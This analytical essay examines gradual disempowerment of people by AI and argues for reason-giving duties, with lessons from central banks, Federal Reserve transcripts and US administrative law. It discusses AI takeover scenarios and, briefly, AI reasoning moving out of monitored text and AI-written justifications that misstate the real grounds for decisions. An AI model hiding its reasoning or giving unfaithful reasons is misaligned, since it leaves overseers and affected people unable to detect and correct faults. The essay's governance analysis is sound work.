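# Duties to give reasons as a safeguard against gradual human disempowerment

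## Gradual disempowerment and the duty to give reasons

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture through many small handovers of work and judgment to AI systems, with no sudden takeover. Ministries, banks and courts would adopt systems that do a job faster or better, and after enough of these changes the people nominally in charge would no longer understand their institutions well enough to redirect them.

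One proposed safeguard against gradual disempowerment is a duty to give reasons. An official or company that makes a consequential decision must give its reasons to someone entitled to judge them, even if software did most of the deciding. Courts and public agencies worked under such duties long before AI existed or anyone proposed the gradual disempowerment hypothesis.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

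In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues begin by asking why governments and markets, despite their faults, broadly produce outcomes that people want. One reason is that people control them explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The other is that institutions depend on human labour and thought. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content, and clerks can delay carrying out orders they find monstrous. People easily overlook the control this dependence gives them, because every society so far has depended on human work.

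AI would weaken both. An agency that can process claims without clerks no longer needs their cooperation, and it loses the people who might have noticed a new rule producing absurd results. People would also have less influence as buyers and voters, since most people's spending power comes from wages and voters can steer a government only as far as they can tell what it is doing. Kulveit and colleagues add that some incentives already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and that AI systems may follow those incentives more effectively than human staff do.

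A country might hope to repair one of these systems by using another, for instance by passing laws to slow automation in the economy. The authors doubt that this would work. Firms that grow rich with few employees can spend the money on shaping legislation. A state that taxes those firms instead of wages has less reason to listen to workers, and people who get most of their news and entertainment from AI systems may come to see the arrangement as normal. *Position*, the version of the paper for the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, uses this spillover between systems to answer the question of whether people would simply notice and coordinate, since the system they would use to respond may have weakened by then.

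The drift could begin well before AI systems replace anyone outright. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on how people use AI assistants in practice, suggests that unaided workers will first face competition from teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their output expresses different values from the work of people alone, important work would move away from human values even though a person takes part in all of it. A person's signature on a decision would then be weak evidence that the decision reflects human judgment.

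Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people keep their standard of living, and may even grow richer, while AI systems make a growing share of the choices that set society's direction. In absolute disempowerment, people lose so much control over resources that they may be unable to meet their basic needs. Relative disempowerment is harder to notice because it need not affect anyone's household budget. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar prospect, in which humanity is numerous and prosperous but has no meaningful influence. It counts the loss as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. A safeguard therefore has less to achieve, because people do not have to make every decision themselves. They need to keep the ability to notice when an institution is going wrong and change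 what it does, which can be called "steerability".

The 2025 paper describes how people could lose the ability to steer a state while its institutions appear intact. In this scenario, elections still take place, parliaments sit and ministers sign decisions. But legislators ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing law means, and AI systems carry out much of the administration. The resulting decisions are too complex for people to review. Voters can still remove a government, but they cannot tell which of its decisions went wrong or what to ask of the next government.

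### How far the economy still depends on people

In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits for US employees came to 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income the economy generates. That puts 2026 on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which the share is below half, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), which draws on Commerce Department data. The figure is a crude gauge of dependence on human labour. The share has fallen because other income, above all corporate profits, has grown faster than pay, so the decline does not mean that pay is falling.

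Owners of capital do not receive all of the other half. The economists DiSalvo and York of the Tax Foundation, a US tax-policy group, calculate in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income* that nearly 17 cents of every dollar of income covers wear on buildings, equipment and software, and about ten cents goes to taxes on production, imports and corporate income. In the second quarter of 2026, employees received 68.3% of what remained, close to their share in the late 1940s but below a peak of about 75% in the 1970s. Capital's share of that net income has risen, but the largest jump came in 2020 and 2021, before the present AI tools reached the market. The 49.6% is therefore poor evidence that AI has already displaced workers, but better evidence of how much people could still lose, since about half of the income of the world's largest economy still goes to people for their work.

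Kulveit and colleagues cite a different measure, the labour share in the Penn World Table, an international database of national accounts. That measure includes an estimate of what the self-employed earn by their own work and divides the total by gross domestic product. The US values were 59.2% for 2019 and 56.8% for 2023 (FRED, *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices*). Comparing the 49.6% with these values would wrongly suggest that the labour share had collapsed.

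### Would people let it happen?

The most developed sociological criticism of the hypothesis is *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, August 2026). Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios assume technology drives history and society only follows. The scenarios include feedback loops that make the danger worse but none that slow it down. They also leave out organised resistance, which disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the early 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded protective rules on AI in 2023. And the scenarios assume a fairly uniform rollout across the world, even though the European Union, China and the United States already govern AI in different ways. Jedlička expects societies to take different paths. Some may slide into disempowerment while others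 revolt or regulate, and the mere expectation of very powerful AI may provoke a reaction strong enough to redirect its development before it arrives. Jedlička calls this reaction the "social singularity".

This criticism is partly right. Kulveit and colleagues describe an outcome that is "global and permanent", but the differences between political systems are good reason to doubt that disempowerment would proceed in the same way and at the same speed in every country. A safeguard that survives in one jurisdiction could matter a great deal.

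The argument from resistance is weaker than it looks, because much past resistance had force because the people resisting were needed, and AI would remove that need. A strike, for example, hurts an employer who needs the strikers' labour. Jedlička notes that the workers now under threat are often skilled professionals, who may organise better than weavers did, but they too will have bargaining power only as long as someone needs their skills. Jedlička also grants that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

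People also need to see what they are resisting. Weavers could see the looms they opposed. But if a benefits agency's software gradually gives less weight to what patients report about their own pain, there is no visible target for protest, and each person harmed may assume their own case was bad luck. The corrective feedback that Jedlička finds missing from the scenarios can start only once somebody notices a fault, so if the criticism is right, it is more important that institutions remain intelligible.

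*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of self-described rough notes on the 2025 paper, raises other objections. It argues that people will still own capital and receive income from it after their labour has lost its value, and that the likelier danger is a few owners ending up with nearly all the power. The writer guesses that a world in which AI reliably does what its owners intend, yet all humans lose control, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The notes add that because the process is gradual, people can respond to problems as they emerge, with AI to help them. In a discussion under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the 2025 paper's authors disputes that last point, arguing that even if everyone had a fully loyal AI representative, those representatives might fail to solve important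 collective action problems.

This dispute matters less to the design of a safeguard than it might seem. A citizen who cannot find out why the state acts as it does has lost influence, whether a few executives benefit or nobody does. One challenge in the notes is harder to set aside. The writer argues that if AI systems are well motivated and more competent than people, handing decisions to them could be very good, and refusing to do so could be a grave mistake. In that case, a safeguard that simply kept humans in every decision-making role would do harm.

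### What counts as a reason

A duty to give reasons does not require a human to make every decision. For example, a warehouse worker with a damaged spine applies for a disability benefit that the law reserves for people who cannot sustain regular work. The agency runs her file through an AI system and refuses the claim. It must then write to her and explain why.

The agency could send the applicant only the outcome, which tells her nothing about why she was refused. Or it could send her everything, including her complete file, the program's source code and the model's millions of numerical weights. Such disclosure is useful because an expert with enough time might find a fault in the material. But the applicant would not find the ground for the refusal there, and even the expert would learn how the system computes its output, not why the agency believes she does not qualify. Somebody might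 reconstruct a reason from the data and code, but the agency would still not have committed itself to one.

Suppose instead that the letter gives her score as 38 out of 100, where the agency requires 50, and identifies an eleven-month gap in her treatment records as the input that lowered the score most. This is a causal explanation, an account of what produced the decision. If the records are wrong, she can now have them corrected. But the explanation doesn't establish whether a gap in treatment should count against anyone. She may have spent those months on a waiting list. If her postcode had lowered the score, an accurate causal explanation would include that too. A human examiner might refuse a claim because he was tired or had just read four fraudulent ones, but nobody would accept either as grounds for the refusal.

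A justifying reason is a consideration that counts in favour of the decision and can be assessed by a reader as good or bad. In a letter refusing a benefit, for example, the agency might explain that the benefit is for people who cannot sustain regular work, and that according to the surgeon's report the applicant can sit for six hours a day. Under the agency's rules, a person who can do six hours of desk work can sustain regular work. The applicant can then produce a later report that contradicts the surgeon's, or deny that the rule covers someone who has never held a desk job. A member of parliament who reads the letter can ask whether six hours is a sensible threshold. Giving the reason also constrains the agency a little, because it should refuse the next applicant with the same report on the same ground, and if it does not, somebody can ask why.

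A reason that justifies a decision may not be what caused it. The system may have refused the claim because of the treatment gap, and the agency may have later added the sentence about sitting because it reads better. The letter would then contain a respectable reason that had no part in the decision. To work as a safeguard, a duty to give reasons must require a reason that both supports the decision and led to it.

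A reason-giving duty is a legal or institutional obligation to state the grounds of a decision to someone entitled to judge them. A statute may impose it on a benefits agency, or a bank may impose it on its own lending department. The agency or bank owes the reasons whatever software it used. The recipient may be the applicant, a tribunal, an auditor or a legislature, and the duty is worth little if the recipient cannot act on the reasons.

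In the warehouse worker's case, a competent doctor could check the stated reason in an afternoon. Checking gets harder as systems become more capable. A system might predict who can sustain work more accurately than any doctor, using patterns across millions of files that nobody can restate as a rule about sitting or lifting. If the agency may use only grounds that people can assess, it will sometimes refuse applicants the system would have correctly approved. Without that requirement, nobody outside the system can tell whether its decisions still serve the purpose for which the legislature created the benefit. Can a duty to give reasons keep people able to understand and redirect their institutions when AI judges better than they do?

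## How reasons could keep institutions steerable, and what that requires

The argument that it can has four steps.

1. People can redirect an institution only if they notice that it is going wrong.
2. Where results are slow to appear or open to dispute, or where the institution itself shapes them, people can notice only if they know the grounds of its decisions.
3. A duty to give reasons lets people know those grounds.
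4. People with authority over the institution can then act on what they have learned.

If all four are true, a duty to give reasons keeps an institution steerable even when AI systems make most of the decisions. But each needs some qualification, and the qualifications show what the duty needs in order to work.

### Testing the argument

Almost by definition, people must notice a fault before they can correct it. But voters may remove a government because prices have risen, without knowing which policy caused the rise, and a badly run firm may go bankrupt before anyone works out why. Such corrections only replace the people in charge, though, and their successors still have to find out what to do differently.

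Results alone often reveal a fault. When a power station fails, the lights go out, and people can tell without a statement of reasons. Other results are less informative. A change in air-quality rules may take decades to affect death rates. Two people who agree on every fact in the warehouse worker's file may still disagree about whether refusing her was a good outcome. If an agency's letters are so confusing that few applicants appeal, the agency can cite the low number of successful appeals as evidence of its accuracy. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an AI-run security service with an unprecedented ability to predict and prevent unrest. Under such a service, calm streets would be poor evidence that people were content.

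Sampling is another way to find faults without reading any reasons. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, points out that an agency deciding huge numbers of claims is in effect a statistical system, so auditors could estimate its rates of error and bias from samples. Independent doctors might re-examine 500 applicants who were refused disability benefits and find that 60 of them qualified. But the doctors would have to apply some definition of disability, and they could not learn from the sample whether it was the right one. Caputo distinguishes routine claims from choices between values, such as how to weigh privacy against security, where reasonable people disagree even when the experts agree on the facts. Auditors have no error rate to measure for those choices, so knowing the reasons for a decision matters most there.

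A duty to give reasons may supply those grounds. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) argues that giving reasons can partly make up for the public's limited ability to oversee its agents in real time. A legislator cannot watch every claims examiner at work, but can later read the reasons they gave over a year. In American administrative law the legality of a decision depends on the reasons the agency gave for it, so the agency has a motive to write them down.

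However, a duty to give reasons directly produces only text. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes how overworked officials might rubber-stamp one AI system's recommendations while generative AI reliably produces reasons for them. A program given only the warehouse worker's file and the word "refused" could write the sentence about sitting for six hours a day, and she could not tell whether it gave the actual reason for the refusal.

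So the duty must require reasons that actually led to the decision and that a reader can assess. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* discusses which accounts people should accept once an organisation has had to explain its system, and says that citizens cannot be expected to abide by outputs based on standards they could reasonably reject. The duty must also cover the decisions that matter. An agency might explain every refusal but never explain why it set the pass mark at 50, or why it accepted a software update that penalises gaps in treatment more heavily.

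Acting on the reasons requires still more. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* describes accountability as a process in which an organisation provides information, justifies its conduct and then faces consequences. Consequences depend on the first two steps, because people who cannot understand a decision cannot contest it, and the organisation then misses complaints that would have alerted it to a fault. But good information does not guarantee consequences. Caputo uses "scrutability" to mean how easily outsiders can understand government action, and treats it as a precondition for accountability. AI tools could make it easier for members of Congress to question an agency's record, but they cannot make members oversee an agency they would rather blame for unpopular results.

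Finally, people have to be able to do all this year after year, even though institutions that don't explain their decisions may work faster. If the duty to give reasons lapses partway through, it will only have delayed disempowerment.

### The six conditions

A reason-giving duty therefore needs six things to preserve steerability. Each can fail in a way that somebody watching for it could detect.

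| Condition | What it requires | How failure would show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | The duty reaches every decision that sets the institution's course, including the choice of system, its thresholds and its updates. | The agency explains each refusal, but nobody has to explain why the pass mark rose from 50 to 55. |
| Adequate content | The institution states a justifying reason specific enough for a reader to dispute. | Two applicants could swap letters without noticing. |
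| Faithfulness | The stated reason actually drove the decision. | Applicants who fix the stated problem receive a second refusal on a new ground. |
| Scrutiny | Somebody competent and independent looks for faults in the reasons. | Reviewers approve files into which an auditor has planted errors. |
| Power to redirect | Someone who finds a bad reason can change the decision and the practice behind it. | The same criticism appears in the auditor's report every year. |
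| Durability under competition | The duty survives when rivals that do not explain themselves are faster or cheaper. | Exemptions for urgent cases spread until they cover most cases. |

A duty to give reasons can meet five of these conditions and still achieve little. Suppose an agency gives detailed, faithful reasons for everything it does, and a tribunal reads them all, but the tribunal can only send a bad decision back to the system that made it. The tribunal would understand the agency well but could not change it.

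Most of the conditions, however, can be partly met. A tribunal that reads one file in fifty will probably still find a fault that affects thousands of people. A designer with a limited budget should therefore spend it on whichever condition is closest to failing completely.

### Danaher's threat of algocracy

All six conditions assume that people can understand the grounds of a decision that an AI system helped to make. The philosopher John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) gives reasons to doubt this. Algocracy is a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part in them, which can happen without any machine seizing power. Danaher's concern is opacity, the possibility that nobody can follow how such systems work. He sets aside the more familiar worry that they collect personal data in secret.

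He models his argument on one about rule by experts, which the philosopher David Estlund calls "epistocracy". If political questions have better and worse answers, and some people are better at finding them, it seems to follow that those people should decide. Estlund resists the conclusion because citizens must be able to understand and accept the grounds on which others rule them. Danaher replaces the experts with algorithms. His argument has two premises:

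- Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and comprehend them.
- Increasing reliance on algorithmic systems limits how far people can do either.

Increasing reliance on such systems therefore threatens legitimacy, which a public body needs to coerce people rightfully. Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on results as well as procedure. A trial that tortured witnesses would be illegitimate even if its verdicts were accurate, and so would a respectful trial that reliably reached terrible verdicts. He therefore has to weigh lost comprehension against better results, which makes his case harder to prove than the premises alone suggest.

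Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse. People usually stock warehouses by grouping similar things, with books in one place and furniture in another. Amazon's software assigns each item to whatever shelf has room, so unrelated products sit side by side. This wastes less and moves stock faster. Workers understand the purpose of the arrangement, but they cannot find anything without a route from the software. Danaher fears that public decision-making could shift in the same way, from systems that are easy to follow to ones that nobody can follow.

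Danaher argues that citizens need to understand more than a system's purpose. He considers a system that selects taxpayers for investigation. Citizens might know that it picks the people most likely to be evading tax without knowing which factors lead it to pick someone. If the state is to treat citizens as moral equals, he says, they must be able to examine and criticise those factors, though not in extreme detail. A duty to give reasons therefore rules out the common shortcut of saying only that "the system identifies likely evaders". That may justify having the system, but it gives a particular taxpayer no reason why she is being investigated.

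Designers could in principle build systems that people can understand, but Danaher sees three obstacles. Companies and agencies keep their methods secret to protect profits or to stop people from gaming the system. Machine-learning systems generate their own rules, which even their programmers may be unable to interpret. And each new algorithm joins many others, so understanding one of them may not be enough to explain the result.

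#### Why he doubts resistance

Danaher thinks blocking or dismantling these systems would be difficult, because they are everywhere and people have stopped noticing them. He also doubts it would be right, because removing them could sacrifice their benefits. An understaffed tax authority that uses software to find evaders can help pay for more public services. Software might even be fairer than officials with unconscious biases, although he grants that programmers can build their own biases into it.

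#### Why he doubts the four accommodations

The alternative is to keep the systems and find some way for people to go on participating. Danaher considers four.

Human review is the most familiar safeguard. If nobody can interpret the system, a reviewer has no basis for judging its decisions. If only specialists can interpret it, citizens and judges will have to take their word, and experts will rule in place of the algorithm. People already depend on experts for much of what they know about government, but Danaher regards this as a compromise worth escaping, which gets worse as the gap in knowledge widens.

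Drugs or implants that enhance human thinking might narrow the gap between citizens and experts. But Danaher expects algorithms to work in ways far beyond even the most capable human, so modest enhancement would not close the larger gap between humans and algorithms. The technology might also arrive too late or reach only the rich.

Citizens could monitor the powerful with their own cameras and recorders, a practice called "sousveillance", or watching from below. This works when officials do the reasoning, but a recording of an official reading out a computer's verdict doesn't show how the computer reached it.

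Personal AI assistants could interpret these systems for each citizen. Danaher objects that large organisations hold the data that makes such tools valuable, and that most people would depend on someone else to build their assistant. He also expects people to defer to their assistants, and cites chess as evidence. He reports that teams of humans and computers were playing better at the time than either alone, but that the best teams did not include the best human players, who were too inclined to overrule the computer. A citizen with an excellent assistant might likewise do best by accepting whatever it recommended, and would then receive decisions without understanding them.

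Some philosophers would reply that the assistant becomes part of the citizen's own mind, as a notebook might. Danaher answers that legitimate participation requires conscious understanding, and that a person using a calculator does not consciously understand the steps it performs. His most hopeful suggestion combines legal limits with human enhancement. The law would restrict public bodies to systems that the most capable people can review, and enhancement would raise many more people to that level. A duty to give reasons could be the legal part of this plan.

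### What AI progress has changed since 2016

Danaher wrote that machine-learning systems often could not explain their outputs to their programmers. Language models can now write an explanation in ordinary words for anyone who asks. Caputo gives the example of a letter that lists the jobs a disability claimant could still do and the evidence she would need to win an appeal. He adds that the explanation must reflect the actual reasons for the decision, since an agency could otherwise use the same technology to discourage appeals. This progress has made adequate content much easier to produce, but it does not ensure that the explanation is true.

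The objection to personal assistants has also weakened, because people can now use a commercial product to work through a long file instead of building their own. But they still depend on the company that built it, and the agency has everyone's files while the applicant has only her own.

*Who's in Charge?* argues that relying on an assistant is disempowering only if it has certain effects, such as distorting someone's view of reality or leading them to make value judgments that are not authentically their own. An applicant loses nothing by letting an assistant find the deadline for an appeal, but she loses something important if she accepts its opinion that the refusal of her application was fair when she would have disagreed after reading the file.

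Chess engines are now far stronger than they were in the mid-2010s, so Danaher's claim about mixed teams of humans and engines may no longer hold. Optimists used those teams to show that people would remain useful partners. If an engine plays better alone, a human partner who wants to win should just play the moves it chooses. That would support Danaher's worry about deference more strongly than his original example did. More capable AI also strengthens his doubts about enhancement, because human minds would have further to go to catch up.

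### Is opacity the real problem?

Danaher's critics question whether opacity matters as much as he thinks. Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations owed to the public. Volkov adds that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to have those obligations in the relevant sense, so the usual standards of legitimacy apply to them with less force.

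*The contractual vacuum* describes a Dutch case in which opacity led to such a violation. The District Court of The Hague found that a system for detecting welfare fraud breached the right to private life because its interference with that right was not transparent or foreseeable enough. This fits Volkov's account, since the court tied the opacity to a specific right.

Someone can accept Volkov's main point and still support a duty to give reasons. The argument for the duty is that opacity stops people from noticing faults, including violations of their rights, and this would be true even if opacity were harmless in itself. Volkov's point about algorithms matters less to the duty, because the agency owes reasons whatever software it uses.

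Another criticism is that human decisions are opaque too. Defenders of the "symmetry thesis" hold that a decision should be judged by what was decided and whether it was justified, not by whether a machine made it. There is good evidence that people's accounts of their own reasoning are unreliable. Researchers who studied bail hearings found that judges cited a complex set of considerations, such as the defendant's ties to the community, but mostly followed the prosecutor's recommendation. Caputo also notes that legal rules requiring agencies to state their true reasons have limited effect, because outsiders cannot easily see how officials think.

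This is a good argument against holding machines to a standard that no official meets, but a duty is still needed, and it should apply to decisions by people as well. A thousand examiners have different hidden habits, some of which offset each other, whereas a single system can apply the same hidden habit to every applicant in the country. Caputo notes that correcting one examiner on appeal changes little, while correcting the system improves every later decision. Finding a fault therefore matters more when one system replaces many examiners, because an undetected fault does more harm and a detected one is easier to repair.

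### Trust where nobody can check

People may also trust AI most where they are least able to oversee it. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, calls this the "legitimacy paradox". Institutions hand decisions to AI partly because a system pursuing a known objective looks more impartial than an administrator using personal judgment. This appearance of impartiality is most persuasive in fields too complex for anyone to verify the results.

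Sahoo argues that safeguards can make disempowerment worse. Suppose a government creates a public register where citizens can object to automated decisions. People see their objections listed and apparently reviewed, and they become more willing to let the government automate further. They do not notice that the reviewers are AI systems and that almost no objection succeeds. Sahoo calls this "legitimacy laundering". A duty to give reasons could have the same effect, since a fluent, courteous letter may reassure an applicant whether or not the reasons in it are true.

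To support the wider argument, Sahoo models how people lose the capacity to contest AI decisions. In the model, next year's capacity equals this year's multiplied by

1 − 0.08*D* − 0.09*u*

where *D* is the share of decisions delegated to AI and *u* is 1 if people leave their capacity unused and 0 otherwise. With full delegation and no use, capacity falls by 17% a year and halves in under four years. In the simulations, safeguards such as registers postpone the point of no return from about 18 years to about 25 but do not prevent it.

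Those dates deserve little weight. Sahoo chose the two rates by analogy with studies of skill loss and outsourcing, and no term in the equation can make capacity grow, so the decline follows from the assumptions. The paradox does not depend on the model, however. It plausibly explains how a duty that meets only some of the six conditions could be worse than none, by giving people unfounded confidence. One protection is to publish how often challenges succeed, and how often a successful challenge changes the agency's practice as well as the individual decision. A very low success rate could mean either that the system makes few errors or that challenges miss them, so auditors would also need to plant known errors and see whether anyone catches them.

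### Information is not leverage

The most serious objection is that reasons give people information, whereas much of their past influence came from institutions needing them. A government could explain exactly why it was cutting pensions and have no need to listen, even if pensioners understood the explanation and rejected all of it.

The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) describes a form of influence that would disappear if software replaced officials. A liberal state depends on internal resistance from officials with different views and incentives, who argue over what it should do. The framers of the US Constitution relied on this resistance when they divided power between institutions, since they assumed that people would staff all of them. An official who demands a justification before carrying out an order can also refuse to carry it out. If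 software takes over that official's work, a duty to give reasons may preserve the justification, but the possibility of refusal disappears.

The law can restore some of this dependence. For example, an agency would depend on a tribunal if its refusals of benefits had no legal effect until the tribunal accepted its reasons. Sahoo proposes going further and requiring people to deliberate over some high-impact choices themselves, arguing that the ability to deliberate weakens without use. Either rule would give people a role in the process that the institution could not lawfully remove.

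A tribunal's ruling has force because officials obey it, and a government that could replace disobedient officials with software would have less to fear from ignoring the tribunal. A duty to give reasons cannot supply that force by itself, but it can help people use the leverage they have by showing them which decisions to oppose and when a promised correction has not happened. For now, governments depend on people's work and taxes, so voters and civil servants can insist on legal powers to go with the reasons. They would have much less to bargain with if they waited until that dependence had ended.

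## What central banks and expert agencies show about delegating through reasons

Governments have long handed decisions to bodies that know more than the people supervising them. Few members of parliament could set an interest rate or decide how much soot in the air is safe, so they leave such choices to central banks and regulators and require those bodies to explain their decisions. These arrangements are the best working precedents for a duty to give reasons when AI systems do much of the judging.

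### How a central bank answers for its decisions

Governments give central banks control of interest rates because politicians are tempted to cut rates to create a short boom, even though inflation follows later. In Britain, the finance minister (the Chancellor of the Exchequer) still sets the inflation target, currently 2%, and a committee at the Bank of England chooses the interest rate it thinks will achieve it. Every three months the Bank publishes forecasts, which anyone can later compare with what happened. It also publishes minutes of each rate decision, including how the committee members voted, and members of parliament question the Governor in public.

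If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the Governor must also write an open letter to the Chancellor. The letter must explain why inflation missed the target, what the committee is doing about it and how long inflation will take to return to 2%. If inflation is still that far off three months later, the Governor must write again. The first letter came in April 2007, after inflation reached 3.1%.

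The letter's most useful feature is that the Bank does not control when it is due. The government fixed the margin in advance and a separate statistics office measures inflation, so the Bank cannot choose to leave a miss unexplained. A similar rule could require a benefits agency to explain itself publicly whenever tribunals overturn more than, say, 30% of the refusals they hear. But the letter carries no penalty. Andrew Bailey remained Governor after writing a series of them during the inflation that peaked at 11.1% in October 2022.

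The published forecasts had a more concrete effect. Everyone could see how badly the Bank had underestimated that inflation, so people could tell that something was wrong with its economic model without understanding it. In 2023 the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His 2024 report criticised outdated software and the way the Bank presented its forecasts, and the Bank agreed to change both.

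### What happened when the Federal Reserve published its transcripts

A duty to explain could extend to the whole discussion behind a decision. This might lead people to prepare more carefully, or to start speaking to look good on the record. An accident at the Federal Reserve allowed researchers to study which happens.

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help staff prepare minutes. Members believed that staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, after pressure from politicians, the chair, Alan Greenspan, discovered and revealed that staff had transcribed the tapes before erasing them and had kept the transcripts. The Fed quickly agreed to publish the old transcripts, and soon afterwards agreed to publish future ones after five years. Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland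 pronouncements". Researchers can test this by comparing what members said when they expected privacy with what they said once they expected readers.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, used software that sorts text by topic to measure how meetings changed after 1993. Meetings became less interactive, more scripted and more focused on numbers. But the economy also changed after 1993, which alone could have altered the discussion, so the study compared newcomers with experienced members at the same meetings. Everyone at a meeting faces the same economic news, but newcomers have more of a reputation to build, so publication should affect them more.

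Publication seems to have made newcomers both work harder and conform more. In the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare, newcomers cited more numbers and covered more topics relative to their experienced colleagues. In the more spontaneous discussion of what to do about interest rates, they interjected less, kept to fewer topics and used less dissenting language.

To compare the effects of better preparation and conformity, Hansen and colleagues measured how far other members took up the topics that each speaker raised. Newcomers became more influential by this measure after 1993, especially with Greenspan, which suggests that preparation mattered at least as much as conformity. However, the measure tracks only topics, not whether the committee set better interest rates. Members may also have learned less from one another once they began reading from scripts. Riboni, Ruge-Murcia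 and Tran find in *Deliberation and Policy Outcomes* that committee members do learn from one another during a meeting.

Voting records are another reason for caution. Calomiris (2020) reports that from 1957 to 2013 the presidents of the regional Reserve Banks dissented 241 times and the Fed's governors in Washington 208 times. But governors cast only four of the 76 dissents from 1994 onwards, falling from five or six a year to one every five years. Calomiris attributes the decline to negotiating embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. The transcripts cannot be the whole explanation, since they also covered the regional presidents, whose dissents fell only from about 4.6 a year to 3.6. If Calomiris is right, the public record now shows more agreement than there was.

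A designer who requires a record of all deliberation should therefore expect some of it to move off the record. Similarly, if developers train an AI model to make the text it writes while working look good, some of its reasoning could move out of that text. Requiring only the reasons for the final decision is a more modest demand and gives people less to hide.

### A court that found the reasons missing

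In May 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court enforced this more modest demand against the European Central Bank. Since 2015 the bank had bought more than €2 trillion of public bonds to raise inflation towards its target. A group of Germans complained that it was straying into economic policy, which belongs to national governments. The EU's Court of Justice had approved the purchases in 2018, but the German judges voted seven to one not to follow that judgment. They objected that the bank had not shown it had weighed the benefits for inflation against side effects on savers, house prices and government borrowing. Germany's own central bank would have to stop taking part unless the European Central Bank explained within three months how it had struck that balance.

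The judges did not need to know whether the purchases were good monetary policy to see that an account of an important trade-off was missing. Non-experts can often spot such a gap. The European Central Bank then released documents to the German government and parliament, the parliament declared itself satisfied in July, and the purchases continued. But an outsider could not tell from the documents alone whether the bank had weighed the side effects all along or only claimed afterwards that it had.

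The ruling also started a dispute about who had the right to demand reasons. The European Commission opened proceedings against Germany in 2021 because a German court had overridden the EU's court, and closed them later that year after Germany gave assurances. A duty to give reasons should specify in advance which body judges them.

### How American courts review an agency's reasons

American law has a stricter rule against late reasons, under which courts judge an agency's decision only by the reasons the agency gave when it made the decision. The rule is named after *SEC v. Chenery*, a 1943 Supreme Court case. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had relied on earlier court decisions about managers' duties to stop the managers of a utility company from profiting on shares they bought during the company's reorganisation. The Supreme Court found that those decisions did not support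 the order, and it refused to consider the better argument that the SEC's lawyers now offered.

The SEC then reconsidered the case, reached the same result with reasons drawn from its own experience and powers, and won in the Supreme Court in 1947. So a person who defeats an agency's reasons may still lose. The Chenery rule at least makes the agency itself adopt a ground it can defend, and the next company can hold the agency to that ground. But the rule excludes only reasons given after the decision is issued, so an agency can still decide first and write its reasons before publishing.

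To apply the rule, judges need the administrative record, which is the evidence, analysis and public comments that the agency had before it. Caputo traces this kind of review to railway regulation. Congress created the first modern regulatory agency, the Interstate Commerce Commission, in 1887, and judges soon found they could not assess its economics. By 1913 the Supreme Court had settled on checking whether the commission had enough evidence and had followed a fair procedure. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 made such review the norm across the federal government.

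Courts later began to examine the reasoning itself more closely, which lawyers call "hard-look review". In a 1971 case about a motorway through a park in Memphis, the Supreme Court told judges to examine the whole record and ask whether the agency had considered the relevant factors and whether it had made a clear error of judgment. It also rejected explanations that officials had written for the lawsuit. In 1983 the Court reviewed a regulator's decision to scrap a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. The regulator said that manufacturers would fit belts that drivers could detach. The Court sent the decision back because the regulator had not explained why it did not just require airbags.

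As in the German case, the judges found a gap without being experts. Caputo's history also shows the limit of this method. Courts could make agencies give reasons but could not ensure that the reasons were good. Justice John Paul Stevens reportedly admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency," during the Court's deliberations over a technical clean-air case in 1984.

AI could weaken hard-look review further. Because an agency must answer every serious objection in writing, someone has had to read the objections and might notice a good one. An AI system could write a plausible answer to each objection without any official considering it. Judges would then have less reason to trust the record, even though it would look more thorough than before.

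### What all this explaining costs

Caputo sees these procedures as repeated attempts to escape a "capability-accountability trap". New technology creates problems that only expert agencies can handle, but the more expert an agency becomes, the less courts, legislators and the public can follow what it does. Lawmakers and judges respond by requiring more hearings, records and reasons. They rarely remove the old requirements, so the procedures eventually become too complicated to follow. Caputo calls the resulting delay, expense and defensive paperwork the "scrutability tax".

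In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency lowered the annual limit for fine particles in the air from 12 micrograms per cubic metre to 9. Changing this one number took three years. The agency had to process 700,000 comments and published a 200-page preamble, although the law requires only a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose. The agency would have spent some of that time reviewing the science anyway, so the example does not show how much time the explaining added. But the preamble also fails as an explanation, because hardly anyone affected by the limit will read it.

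Agencies write at such length because they are writing for a judge. Companies that may sue send detailed technical objections, and the agency's lawyers concentrate on those, even when a campaign has produced a million form letters. A construction company that can afford to litigate therefore has more influence than children with asthma. Firms and campaigners who have learned to use the existing procedures then resist simpler ones. Caputo thinks this is partly why the internet changed American government so little.

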